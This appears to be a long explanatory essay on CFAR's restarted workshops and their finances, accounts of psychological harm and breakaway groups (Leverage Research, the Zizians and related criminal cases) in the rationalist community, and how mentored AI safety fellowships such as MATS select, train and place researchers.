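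Sabien thinks at least 95 per cent of participants had no trouble of this kind. Among roughly 1,900 guests, however, even 2 per cent would be 38 people. He distinguishes professionals who always have a guest's interests at heart from those who make an exception when they see a use for someone, and he would not want anyone he loves to be vulnerable in front of the second group. He also gives little weight to assurances that the staff have changed, because in his experience they corrected one fault after another and then found new ways to go wrong.

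Salamon rejects the central charge. She says she always felt a duty of care and generally told guests when she had an aim such as recruiting them for AI safety. She admits mistakes in how CFAR shaped a group's beliefs. She accepts that she harmed some people by trying to reason with parts of their minds that could not cope with outside pressure, though she says few of them were guests at mainline workshops. A commenter pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than those who hide it, and Salamon agreed that disclosure did not make her neutral.

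A former colleague who had worked on AIRCS supported her. He described how uncomfortable it was to spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then decide quickly, in a staff meeting, that the person was not good enough for MIRI. But he knew of no case of staff exploiting or mistreating a participant. Another commenter was unsure how far he agreed with Sabien. He thought CFAR had often been very helpful but had also damaged people's thinking by giving newcomers too little say in how the group described itself.

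Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Sabien says he is not free to give details. One reader complained that a general warning leaves CFAR under a suspicion nobody can dispel, since there is no specific act to defend or apologise for. Sabien answered that he would have preferred to speak more plainly. He also noted that readers' votes on his warning were almost evenly split, as one would expect if the workshops had harmed a few people and left most unhurt. The votes would also split this way if readers disagreed about whom to trust. Sabien's testimony deserves weight because he worked at CFAR for years and knew several of the present staff, but readers can't tell from it how serious the harm was.

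Salamon acknowledged his opposition in her appeal for money. She said that several old friends and former colleagues had quietly doubted whether restarting was a good idea, although a sizeable majority of those she heard from were enthusiastic. She also disclosed that CFAR was considering bringing back Michael Smith, so that donors who objected could choose not to give. About seven years earlier, CFAR had said publicly that he would hold no staff or volunteer role.

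Two former instructors, Renshin and Adam Scholl, publicly welcomed the restart. One former member of staff credited CFAR with making him more confident, more practical and more willing to disagree. Leah, who had taught there for a year, used to describe her job as teaching "defensive driving for your brain". Some of her colleagues had joined to reduce existential risk, but she had not, and she was glad to see the new emphasis on exploration. Her recollection suggests that some CFAR classes were cause-neutral even while other staff were looking for recruits.

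### The workshops of 2025 and 2026, and the money

Salamon had hesitated to run workshops again mainly because she did not know whether she could stop treating guests as a means to an end. The November workshop relieved her. She felt relaxed, and the staff enjoyed reading the feedback forms. An instructor, Jack Carroll, told her that he had liked the participants for the first time instead of feeling at war with them. He later said this was an exaggeration. He had always liked people, but at earlier workshops he had felt obliged to represent CFAR and its skills, and had hidden between classes whenever he could. These accounts are good evidence that the work had become easier for the staff, but only indirect evidence about the guests.

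The November workshop lost about $28,400. A workshop with 25 full-price guests would make a profit, but CFAR charges young people and those on lower incomes much less. At the end of 2025, CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months. It planned about four workshops in 2026 and expected to lose about $130,600 on them. Administration would cost another $72,000 and developing new classes about $25,000. The house in Bodega Bay would cost $20,000 to $50,000 after income from other groups and savings on CFAR's own events. The total comes to between $250,000 and $280,000, so Salamon asked for about $200,000 in donations to get comfortably through the year.

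In earlier years, donors worried about AI might have covered such a gap. Salamon said that if CFAR could not survive under its new principles, she would close it rather than go back to the old ones. CFAR could also sell the house, which would pay for a few years of work at its current modest level.

After the January workshop near Austin, CFAR announced another in the San Francisco Bay Area, from 30 September to 4 October 2026. CFAR kept the same format and again described the workshop as a small convention for people who enjoy rationality as a hobby, so the staff had evidently not decided after January to start over. According to the announcement, there had been only two earlier workshops since the restart, which would make this the second of 2026, compared with the four CFAR had planned. Running fewer workshops saves money, since each was expected to lose about $30,000, but also gives the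 staff fewer chances to find out whether the new approach works.

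## Participants who came to harm, and groups that broke away

Sabien gave no details when he warned about CFAR's restart, but other people have described harm in and around these organisations at length. Several had breakdowns. American authorities also link six violent deaths to a small group that had turned against CFAR and MIRI. Many people come to no harm from believing that humanity may soon die out, using techniques to change their own minds, or living among people who share that belief and those techniques. These cases raise the question of whether the three become dangerous in combination.

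Former members' accounts are testimony, and colleagues dispute parts of them. The deaths and criminal charges are documented, but a charge does not establish guilt. Any explanation of why these events happened is an inference.

### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders led Leverage Research, which tried to improve the world by working out how people think. Its members lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland, until the original organisation broke up in 2019. Leverage was separate from CFAR and MIRI but belonged to the same social world.

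*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Ozy Brennan, 2025) describes the methods used at Leverage Research. The group's Connection Theory was meant to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together, and members charted their own minds to find and resolve their problems. They also practised "belief reporting", which meant firmly intending to tell the truth and then saying what they really believed. Someone who was briefly annoyed with her partner might report that she did not love him, and leave him.

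Leverage's researchers later took up bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny, unnoticed signals. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but many then began to take the occult literally. By Brennan's account, even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around people's beliefs about magic, and the organisation split into factions that fought one another with rituals.

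Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage, published her account in October 2021. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) quotes passages in which she says that trainers did deep psychological work on people they lived with, relied on for friendship or made funding decisions about. She says that senior members worked on junior ones but junior members never worked on senior ones. By her account, Leverage's plan for saving the world required young people to become the equals of Elon Musk, and a supervisor told her that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived. She says she needed years after leaving to trust her own judgement again.

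Brennan's interviewees said that no single person was to blame. A trainer might break someone down in a six-hour session and then lie awake with panic attacks from sessions she had undergone herself. Experiences also differed widely, and some of Leverage's teams stayed fairly normal to the end. Each team kept its research secret from the others, so the healthier teams could not see what was going wrong elsewhere.

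### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor, who had been a researcher at MIRI, wrote her post within days of Curzi's. She argued that most of what people found shocking about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

Taylor had joined MIRI in 2015, turning down a job at Google. Around 2017 its leaders came to expect human-level AI much sooner, and much of the research became secret. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when such AI would arrive, because open discussion might bring it closer. Much of her social life was "debugging", in which one person tries to find and fix the faults in another's thinking. Salamon did a lot of this, Taylor wrote, and people with more standing usually debugged those with less. When Taylor asked a CFAR instructor whether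 the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, he said yes. Salamon later told her that only some people had planned this, and that CFAR usually accepted people who didn't want to change.

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break. She had been taking psychedelic drugs, partly to fix several deep problems at once. She believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and for days she barely moved for fear of hurting those around her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and then two weeks in a halfway house, followed by months of severe depression.

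Taylor knew of at least three other people in the immediate circle who had entered psychiatric hospitals, including at least one who had worked at MIRI for a significant time. Another man, who had attended several CFAR events, became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker, stole her car and went to jail. Taylor thinks the atmosphere at MIRI contributed to her own illness. She asks whether it was surprising that she came to believe her thoughts could help to destroy the world, after hearing for more than a year that a blog post might.

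Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, replied that she had left out a more likely cause. He said most of the people in the cluster had been involved with Michael Vassar, a former head of the institute, or with the Zizians, the group that authorities later linked to the killings. Alexander alleged that Vassar's circle encouraged people to take psychedelics, to distrust society and to avoid psychiatric treatment. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this, and he did not think Vassar meant to make anyone psychotic. Vassar disputed the account. After the two men talked, Alexander reported that they agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 but disagreed about whether Vassar had caused it.

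Taylor answered that Alexander was crediting Vassar with much the same power over minds that Leverage's members had attributed to one another. Most readers seem to have sided with Alexander. Taylor's follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), notes that her first post had fallen from over 200 points to 61, while Alexander's comment had 382.

A colleague from MIRI believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. But someone who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR rejected the comparison with Leverage, and was confident that the harm there had been more widespread and of a different kind.

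The dispute over causes is hard to settle because the possible causes were present at the same time. In 2017 Taylor was under pressure at work, spending time with critics of MIRI, sleeping badly and taking drugs. The presence of MIRI's concerns in her delusions is weak evidence about what made her ill, since psychotic delusions tend to draw on whatever the person has been thinking about. Taylor does not regret choosing MIRI. She had no reason to think that Google or a university would have been better for her.

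### The Zizians

Outsiders named the Zizians after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Her associates do not use the name, and they deny having a leader. They combined veganism and anarchism with fear of AI and believed that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values and even different genders.

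LaSota attended several CFAR events. Salamon tried to keep her out of a later fellowship because of her strange beliefs and behaviour, but a committee overruled her. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota. By then she and her friends had come to see CFAR and MIRI as corrupt. They accused both of discriminating against transgender women and misusing donations.

In 2019 several of them put on masks and handed out pamphlets at a CFAR event. According to Taylor, the site's administrators called the police, who sent a SWAT team and arrested the protesters. CFAR had not made that call, although one of its executives had contacted the police about the group before. Taylor first heard that someone had reported a gun, but the protesters had none.

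The first of the six deaths came three years later. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states and none of their cases had gone to trial. The table gives the latest known status of each case concerning the deaths.

| Date and place | Who died | State of the case |
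|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group. Her landlord, Curtis Lind, shot her and said that she and others had attacked him. | Two alleged attackers face a murder charge, on the theory that their attack led to her death. Trial due in January 2027. |
| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Prosecutors charged their daughter, Michelle Zajko, in June 2026. She denies killing them. |
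| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind, a witness in the first case | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge. He was awaiting trial in February 2026. |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland. The court held a hearing on the exchange of evidence in September 2026. |

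Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty against Youngblut, according to WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026). Another agent shot Bauckholt. In the Pennsylvania case, WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* quotes the district attorney saying he has no "smoking gun". He relies on many smaller pieces of evidence, including shell casings from Zajko's garden in Vermont that matched those at the scene. He alleges she was in the house but did not act alone.

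LaSota's charges are less serious. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania police arrested her in 2023 for obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths, and that she missed her court dates after her release. Maryland police arrested her with Zajko and a third associate in February 2025, and she now faces a federal charge of possessing guns while a fugitive. On 12 November, Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) reported that she would represent herself.

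Andy Ngo, a writer openly hostile to the group, reports in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that LaSota has pleaded not guilty, that Maryland suspended its separate state case against her in August, and that nobody has charged her over any of the killings. Ngo also reports, in *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*, that on 24 November the federal judge refused to release her before trial, calling her a danger and a flight risk.

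LaSota attended CFAR events and later protested against CFAR, and people close to her are accused of murder. The record doesn't establish that anything CFAR taught led to a killing.

### Why such groups formed

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs in the rationalist community, several of which did serious harm. The essay draws on interviews with ten people who had been associated with such groups and on Brennan's own friendships in the community. Those friendships gave Brennan unusual access but made it harder to be impartial.

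Brennan's explanation is partly about who joins. The Sequences seem to promise that people who learn to think properly can solve their problems and help to decide humanity's future. This appeals most to people with serious problems, and many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, unemployed or close to homeless. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were especially likely to join. People with nowhere else to live are easier to mistreat and find it harder to leave.

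But vulnerability can't be the whole explanation. Mike Blume, who gave up his physics doctorate after the summer of 2009, told Brennan that he was coming out of a depression when he joined the shared house. He got out of bed each morning because he felt that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. This belief, which frightened others, helped him recover, and the people around him taught him useful skills. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health.

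Brennan also blames two habits that the community admires. "Taking ideas seriously" means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency" means pursuing one's goals even by unusual methods. Together they remove the delay before acting in which most people would notice that a conclusion is absurd. The Zizians held an obscure version of decision theory under which, in Brennan's summary, they should always escalate when someone threatened them. The reasoning behind such a rule is that nobody gains by threatening a person who is known never to give in. But the rule won't deter a police officer who has never heard of it, and the two sides end up in a fight.

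Most of Brennan's interviewees thought that beliefs of this kind had done more damage than any leader's control. Snyder apparently had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. However, Brennan calls the account of the Zizians speculative, because no former members have come forward to describe the group, and it assumes that the accused did what prosecutors allege.

Fear of extinction may also push people towards harsher ways of changing themselves. Many who believe that AI will soon kill everyone lack the skills to get a job preventing it. If someone thinks that only his depression or poor concentration keeps him from helping to save the world, he will put up with almost anything that might cure it. Salamon's story of Bob, who talked himself back into the work that had burned him out, fits this pattern. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that people lose their sense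 of proportion when every act seems to matter enormously, and a gunfight with the police can feel no more unusual than an argument about the dishes.

Communal living then separates members from people who might object. Leverage housed its researchers, fed them, handled their post and looked after them when they broke down. This was kind, but some found themselves helpless when they left.

Brennan's own cases don't fully fit these explanations, which suggest that belief, technique and shared housing are dangerous in combination. The Singularity Institute's house had all three to some degree, and its members mostly remember learning to drive, playing games and cooking large quantities of eggs. Black Lotus, a camp at Burning Man whose members accuse its leader of serious abuse, built its beliefs around a role-playing game instead of AI. Brennan thinks how a group spends its day is a better predictor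 of harm. Groups that wrote software, published papers or built things tended to stay healthy, while those that spent ten hours at a time discussing their members' feelings and motives did not. Even within Leverage, the team that developed a cryptocurrency did better than the teams that analysed one another.

This fits Salamon's view that people who experiment on their own minds need practical work to help them see their mistakes. The cause could also run the other way, since a group that is already falling apart has more reason to discuss its internal conflicts. Brennan knew how each group had turned out before comparing them, so the pattern needs testing on groups whose outcomes are not yet known.

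### What a few cases can show

One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Abuse and breakdowns happen everywhere, and thousands of people have passed through this community. Whether the cases are too many to be coincidence depends on how many would have occurred anyway.

Taylor lists five people, including herself and the man who went to jail. If her social circle contained 500 people and she was describing three years, that makes 1,500 person-years. Multiplying this by the ordinary yearly rate of such breakdowns gives the expected number of cases. The last column of the table shows how often five or more cases would occur by chance alone, if cases were independent.

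| Ordinary rate per 1,000 people a year | Expected cases in the circle | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.5 | About 1 in 6,000 |
| 1.33 | 2 | About 1 in 20 |
| 3.33 | 5 | More than half |

Under these assumptions, five cases would be strong evidence of a local cause if the ordinary rate were well below 1.3 per thousand, but no evidence if it were above 3 per thousand. If the circle had 2,000 people, the 1.3 threshold would fall to about 0.33 per thousand.

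Nobody knows the right rate for comparison, which would have to come from people of similar age with similar histories of mental illness and drug use. The general population's rate would probably be too low if the community attracts people who are already unwell. Nobody has counted the people in the circle either. Taylor drew up her list after noticing a cluster, which makes a coincidence look more striking than it was. If Alexander and Vassar are right that the cases were related, they were not independent, and something may well have spread from person to person without MIRI or CFAR having started it.

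The killings are even weaker evidence about rates. All six deaths involve one small group, so in estimating a rate they are closer to one event than to six. A single event can show that something is possible, but it is almost no help in estimating how often to expect it.

CFAR's workshops have the opposite problem, because they have had too few participants to reveal a moderate danger. For its 1,900 or so participants, the first month after a workshop adds up to about 160 person-years. If one in a thousand people like them ordinarily became psychotic each year, about 0.16 cases would be expected in that month. Even if workshops tripled the risk, the expected number would be about half a case, and CFAR would probably have seen none.

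### Warnings and safeguards

In 2025 CFAR advised people with a history of mania, hypomania (a milder form of mania) or psychosis to stay away from its workshops, and suggested that anyone still thinking of coming at least consult their psychiatrist. It said there is "some evidence" that meditation retreats, philosophy books and CFAR workshops may all trigger such episodes in people prone to them. CFAR cited no studies or numbers, so the warning does not show that workshops have made anyone ill. It is still a sensible precaution, because people who stay away miss only a workshop, while a psychotic episode can set someone back for years.

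The warning relies largely on guests to screen themselves. A person may not want to mention a past illness, and someone heading for a first episode has no history to mention. CFAR also asks guests not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs, which might protect some of the people the warning misses. Screening by staff has limits too, since Salamon noticed a problem and her colleagues still let LaSota in. Turning someone away also doesn't help that person, who may then spend more time with others who feel rejected.

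CFAR's move to part-time instructors also makes its staff less dependent on one group. Leverage Research says it made similar changes after its break-up, introducing fixed working hours and clear reporting lines and separating work from personal life. Brennan advises individuals to keep their work, housing and therapy apart, to have friends outside the community, and to distrust any long chain of reasoning that ends in hurting someone. Brennan also asks the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of a job in AI safety, and to stay in touch with friends who join a worrying group without forcing them to defend it.

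Complaints have received less attention. CFAR's announcement describes no procedure for reporting an instructor and names nobody outside the organisation who would hear a complaint. Taylor and Curzi both waited years to write about their experiences, then did so in public, where strangers voted on what they wrote.

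## MATS and other mentored research fellowships since 2021

Since 2021, research fellowships have largely taken over the work of the MIRI workshops. They still bring newcomers together, often in Berkeley, but the newcomers spend their time doing research instead of training their own reasoning. Each works with an experienced researcher for a few months and tries to produce something others in the field can use. The main example is MATS (originally Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars), which has supported more than 500 people since late 2021.

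### From Stanford to Berkeley

MATS began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. In late 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $195,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university groups, for a two-month programme in which students would study alignment problems under a mentor. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records about $1 million more for the second cohort, partly to connect the students with alignment researchers in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended about $2 million for the third.

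Ryan Kidd, a co-founder of MATS and now its chief executive, had earned a doctorate in physics and done independent alignment research for the Stanford group. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he credits a workshop around New Year 2022 with giving him the contacts he needed to expand the programme. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, hosted the workshop. Some of the first full-scale cohort's mentors came from MIRI, so MATS drew on much the same community as the earlier workshops.

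According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, that summer's cohort spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. The later figures in the table come from MATS's *Summer 2025*, its *Summer 2026* and its report on its fifth programme. Kidd gave the acceptance rates for 2022 and 2025.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | Not given |
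| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage |
| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 planned | About 5% |

Thirty-one unsigned analyses of MATS admissions, dated May 2026, appear to come from MATS itself (MATS, 2026), though they are not on its main website. They warrant some caution, but their figures are consistent with the others. One of them, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), reports 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025. The 98 fellows that summer amount to about 7 per cent of that number, which matches Kidd's figure. For summer 2026 it reports 2,210 applications and about 120 offers.

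MATS grew quickly on purpose, though some people feared this would lower the field's standards. MATS replied that since summer 2022 it had tried to get as many lines of research going in parallel as was prudent. It accepted that slower, more careful growth would be wiser if dangerous AI were further off.

### Getting in

Applicants for the programme that starts in January 2027 first described their background, named two referees and wrote two answers of 200 to 600 words. They also took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, which MATS says needs no special preparation. Those who want to do experimental work then take tests of coding and "research taste", the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Applicants who get through apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda. Mentors often interview candidates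 or set them another task before ranking them. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS matches the two sets of rankings to make offers.

According to the unsigned analyses, MATS used a language model to screen out summer 2026 applicants who clearly fell short and to grade the rest. For experimental work, research skills counted for 50 per cent of the score, technical skills for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent. Mathematics was one fifth of the technical score, or 7 per cent of the total. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2009 to recruit winners of the International Mathematical Olympiad, but by 2026 a MATS applicant could gain more from being able to build and test machine-learning systems than from mathematical ability.

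These scores are a poor guide to how well a fellow will do. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), facts known at the time of application explain between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A commercial coding test that MATS used for several years predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them. However, each comparison covers fewer than 70 people, all of whom had been admitted. If nearly all of them can code well, the small differences between them may not matter, and the test could still have kept out people who would have struggled.

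*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is an account by an applicant who won a place for autumn 2026. The applicant had studied mathematics and computer science and had no background in AI safety. The application involved answering 14 questions for nine streams, about 4,500 words in all, and the applicant then heard nothing for several weeks. OpenAI's safety team offered a 25-minute interview, which opened with a presentation on a paper the applicant had received the day before. The other eight streams rejected the application. The process took 35 to 40 hours of work, and the applicant had a few days to accept the offer and withdraw from a master's degree that was about to begin.

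The AIRCS workshop that Arthur Milchior attended was also a job interview. MATS mentors knew far less about their applicants as people and chose them mostly on samples of work, so applicants never had to wonder whether a casual conversation was part of the interview.

### Twelve weeks with a mentor

Most fellows work in Berkeley and some in London, normally for forty hours a week over 10 to 12 weeks. How much they choose for themselves depends on the mentor. In one computer security stream, fellows are given a project direction and decide how to pursue it. In another stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at the start. Fellows have about a week to try some out and state their preferences, then start on an assigned project in the second week.

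A mentor meets each fellow for at least an hour a week and usually answers messages in between. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors weekly. The managers help when a project stalls, keep the mentor informed and, according to MATS, may also advise on careers or help submit a paper to a conference. This makes it easier for a busy researcher to take on a beginner, because someone else is watching for problems between their meetings.

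About halfway through, fellows write a research plan. According to MATS's slides from 2024, the plan should be two pages long and contain a timeline, the expected output and a "theory of change", which explains how the research would help reduce the risk. At the end, fellows present their results to other members of the field. About three-quarters then continue for another six to twelve months with pay and mentoring. MATS decides who continues based on mentors' endorsements and assessments by reviewers who don't know whose work they are reading. The extension makes up about 60 per cent of all the time that fellows spend in the programme.

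Life outside the office resembles that of the earlier programmes. MATS provides private rooms and meals, and there are parties, films or hikes each week. In the latest cohort surveyed by January 2026, fellows rated the experience 9.4 out of 10 on average. The Singularity Institute's 2011 minicamp scored almost as high, so such ratings do little to distinguish the programmes. MATS also has a feedback form that only its board can read, a safeguard that CFAR's 2025 announcement didn't mention.

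### Pay, cost and later employment

Unlike the Singularity Institute's visiting fellowship, MATS pays enough for people without savings to take part. After hearing from former fellows, it cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24. Fellows in summer 2026 received $15,000 and a $12,000 computing budget. For winter 2027 the stipend is $19,200, which is $40 an hour again if the programme lasts twelve full weeks, and the computing budget is $24,000.

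A fellow in 2027 could therefore cost MATS $43,200 before housing, food, travel, offices and staff. Open Philanthropy granted about $1 million for the second cohort of 31 fellows, or roughly $32,500 each, assuming no other large funder contributed. Both figures are several times the full price of a CFAR workshop, although a fellowship lasts months rather than days.

Three-quarters of the people who attended MATS before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, according to its home page. In its announcement for autumn 2026, MATS (2026) gave a figure of 80 per cent for those who had finished before 2025. The two figures cover different groups, so the lower one doesn't show that graduates are having more trouble finding work.

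MATS reported on the 36 people who took its extension in spring 2024. Within five months of leaving, 61 per cent were working full time on AI safety, but only 6 per cent, or about two people, had jobs at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were pursuing doctorates, and 17 per cent had not found employment. Someone who counts as working in AI safety may therefore have a short grant and no employer. Since MATS admits people who already want this career, many of them might have entered the field without it.

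Not every former fellow stays in safety research. Three told MATS in 2024 that they were doing other or mixed work, including two who worked on pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage of training that gives a language model most of its general ability.

### Learning research by doing it

MIRI's summer programme and the AIRCS workshops both spent much of their time on rationality training. A former AIRCS recruiter, commenting under *AI safety undervalues founders*, thought the AIRCS workshops were among the field's closest equivalents to MATS in 2018 to 2020. But MATS has no comparable training. According to MATS, people become researchers by working with an experienced mentor, talking to other fellows and getting help from a research manager, supported by workshops and seminars.

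MIRI and CFAR hoped that people who learned to notice their own errors would then do better research. MATS expects people to learn the relevant habits while they do the research. For example, an interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside AI models, might claim to have found the part of a model that detects lies. Her mentor can ask whether that part also responds to fiction or honest mistakes, and she can check by the next day. She practices doubting a result she likes, which CFAR also wanted to teach, but she does it on a question that has an answer.

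This method has become much more practical since MIRI's workshops, because alignment researchers can now experiment on language models. Slow feedback, which Anna Salamon blamed for many of CFAR's mistakes, is less of a problem at MATS, where both the fellow and the mentor can learn from a failed experiment within days that they were wrong. Research is the mentors' main job, so they also come close to meeting Yudkowsky's old requirement that teachers of rationality have serious work in some other difficult field.

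Some of the rationalist community's habits have survived as research methods. MATS has cited "babble and prune", which means coming up with many ideas before discarding the bad ones, and "builder/breaker", in which one side proposes a solution and the other looks for a case that defeats it. Applicants still have to reason about probability, but MATS checks this with a twenty-minute test before they arrive, whereas CFAR workshops tried to improve attendees' reasoning.

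Experiments help much less with strategy, meaning the choice of which problems matter for preventing a catastrophe. A fellow can find out this month whether her lie detector works on a current model, but she has no way to learn whether it will work on a far more capable one, or whether undetected lying is what people should worry about most. CFAR had no good test for that kind of judgement either. Kidd says that MATS has tried workshops and reading groups on strategy many times, but that fellows were less interested in them than in its research seminars. He would bet that the average fellow now spends far more time on experiments, relative to strategy documents, than three years earlier, and he approves.

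In the discussion under Kidd's post, a critic who recruits for Lightcone argued that the quality of fellows had fallen for several cohorts, and that MATS was hard to direct well because almost none of its staff did the kind of research it was meant to encourage. Kidd replied that standards had risen with every programme, citing coding scores, placements and mentors' ratings. The unsigned analyses support neither view very well. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to the winter programme that began in early 2026. But mentors who expect more each year may give the same mark to better fellows, and the critic thought many newer mentors cared only about machine-learning skill.

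Apprenticeship also lacks the kind of trial evidence that supports short training in probability or resistance to bias. Fellows who work beside a good researcher for a year very likely learn something, as doctoral students do. Nobody has shown that they learn more than equally able people who spend the year in an ordinary laboratory, or that what they learn about experiments improves their judgement of existential risk.

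### Whether fellows have to believe in the danger

MATS asks for more than technical skill. Its guide *How to get into MATS* says that applicants should already know the main accounts of how AI could be dangerous, and that it wants people "genuinely committed" to alignment, security and responsible governance, not just a career in AI. Applicants don't need prior experience in AI safety. MATS describes its aim as reducing catastrophic risks, which someone could share if they fear a disaster but doubt that it would kill everyone.

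The summer 2026 application form tested this indirectly by asking applicants to put a list of AI risks in order. Applicants received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their order matched a reference answer. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) reports that 15.1 per cent of applicants in the top fifth by score ended up on at least one mentor's list of preferred candidates, compared with 3.8 per cent in the bottom fifth.

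Much of this gap opened before mentors chose anyone, because people with low scores were less likely to reach the last stage. A random applicant ranked by at least one mentor had a higher score than a random applicant ranked by none about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Among experimental applicants in the last stage, the figure was 61 per cent. People who knew the field well may also have been better researchers, so the analysis doesn't show that MATS turned anyone away for holding the wrong view.

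An applicant who has taken an introductory course can probably reproduce the standard ranking of risks, whether or not she believes it. The Lightcone critic warned more generally that as a field becomes more attractive, more people work out how to satisfy its tests. He claimed that by the end of the programme half of the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all".

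Kidd said this was wrong. Someone who had been a fellow in both 2023 and 2025 took a position between the two. They said most of the later cohort were very concerned about extinction, but a few people they met seemed never to have thought about it. In a poll this person ran, a significant minority of the fellows seemed to have preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The poll is better evidence than either general impression, but a fellow can worry about AI without buying a particular book, and the comment gives no exact numbers.

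Another reader suggested that the change happened because the early cohorts drew on people who had followed AI safety for years and had been waiting for such a programme. On this account, once most of them had attended, later and larger cohorts had to include newcomers.

Fellows can't ignore the mission altogether once they arrive. Mentors rate them on their skill in their subject, ability to carry out research, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", and in 2024 the research plan had to explain how a project would reduce risk. But Kidd agrees that a growing number of mentors care mainly about whether someone can carry out research, and expect strategic judgement to come later. A fellow today therefore has to understand the argument about extinction, or something close to it, and work on a problem that follows from it, but whether she finds the argument convincing is largely up to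 her.

AIRCS had spent days helping doubters think about the danger. MATS mostly leaves this to others, and advises applicants to reach the level of an introductory course such as those run by BlueDot Impact. Fellows therefore don't have to do an exercise like internal double crux on AI risk, but it may also mean that nobody at MATS helps them examine the premise of their work, because everyone assumes they did so before they applied.

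### Four other fellowships

The existential-risk summer fellowship in Cambridge, now run by ERA, developed around a university rather than the Bay Area's offices. It has supported research on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, so its fellows could meet serious people who ranked these risks differently.

PIBBSS, short for "principles of intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems", looks for scholars in subjects such as biology, economics and philosophy who might have something to teach alignment researchers. A biologist who knows how cells in a body cooperate, or how cancer escapes control, may see a problem in AI that a programmer would miss. Most people at MATS, by contrast, join an existing research agenda.

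Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship and gives its fellows desks in an office shared by many AI safety groups. The contacts fellows make there may help newcomers as much as the mentoring does. Kidd describes Constellation as one of a few places that grantmakers and influential people in the field visit often, and thinks people without access to these places are at a disadvantage.

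Unlike MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program is run by an AI company. Reportedly, more than 80 per cent of its first cohort produced papers and more than 40 per cent joined Anthropic. The company learns much more about fellows by working with them for months than it could from an interview, and the fellows learn what the job is like. MIRI wanted much the same from AIRCS, but the fellowship uses a paid research project instead of classes. This arrangement also gives fellows a reason to choose questions that interest the company and to be careful about criticising it.

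People often apply to several of these programmes. The applicant who joined OpenAI's stream at MATS had already been rejected by Astra and by OpenAI's own safety fellowship.

### Mentors, deadlines and Berkeley

A programme built around mentors tends to reproduce their opinions about what is worth studying. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows, while MATS expected to take 80, so whoever chose among the mentors had a large say in what the next group of researchers would work on. MATS says it bases the choice on experts' opinions of each research direction and looks for experts with a range of views.

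In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Jeremy accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems of alignment and replacing them with people studying easier ones. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, one of whom seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow. He said the selection committee had included experts in the mentors' field and considered comments from earlier fellows. Jeremy conceded that he didn't know the details and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had come across. He still thought MATS had a responsibility to do better than the field as a whole, and that relying on a committee was no excuse.

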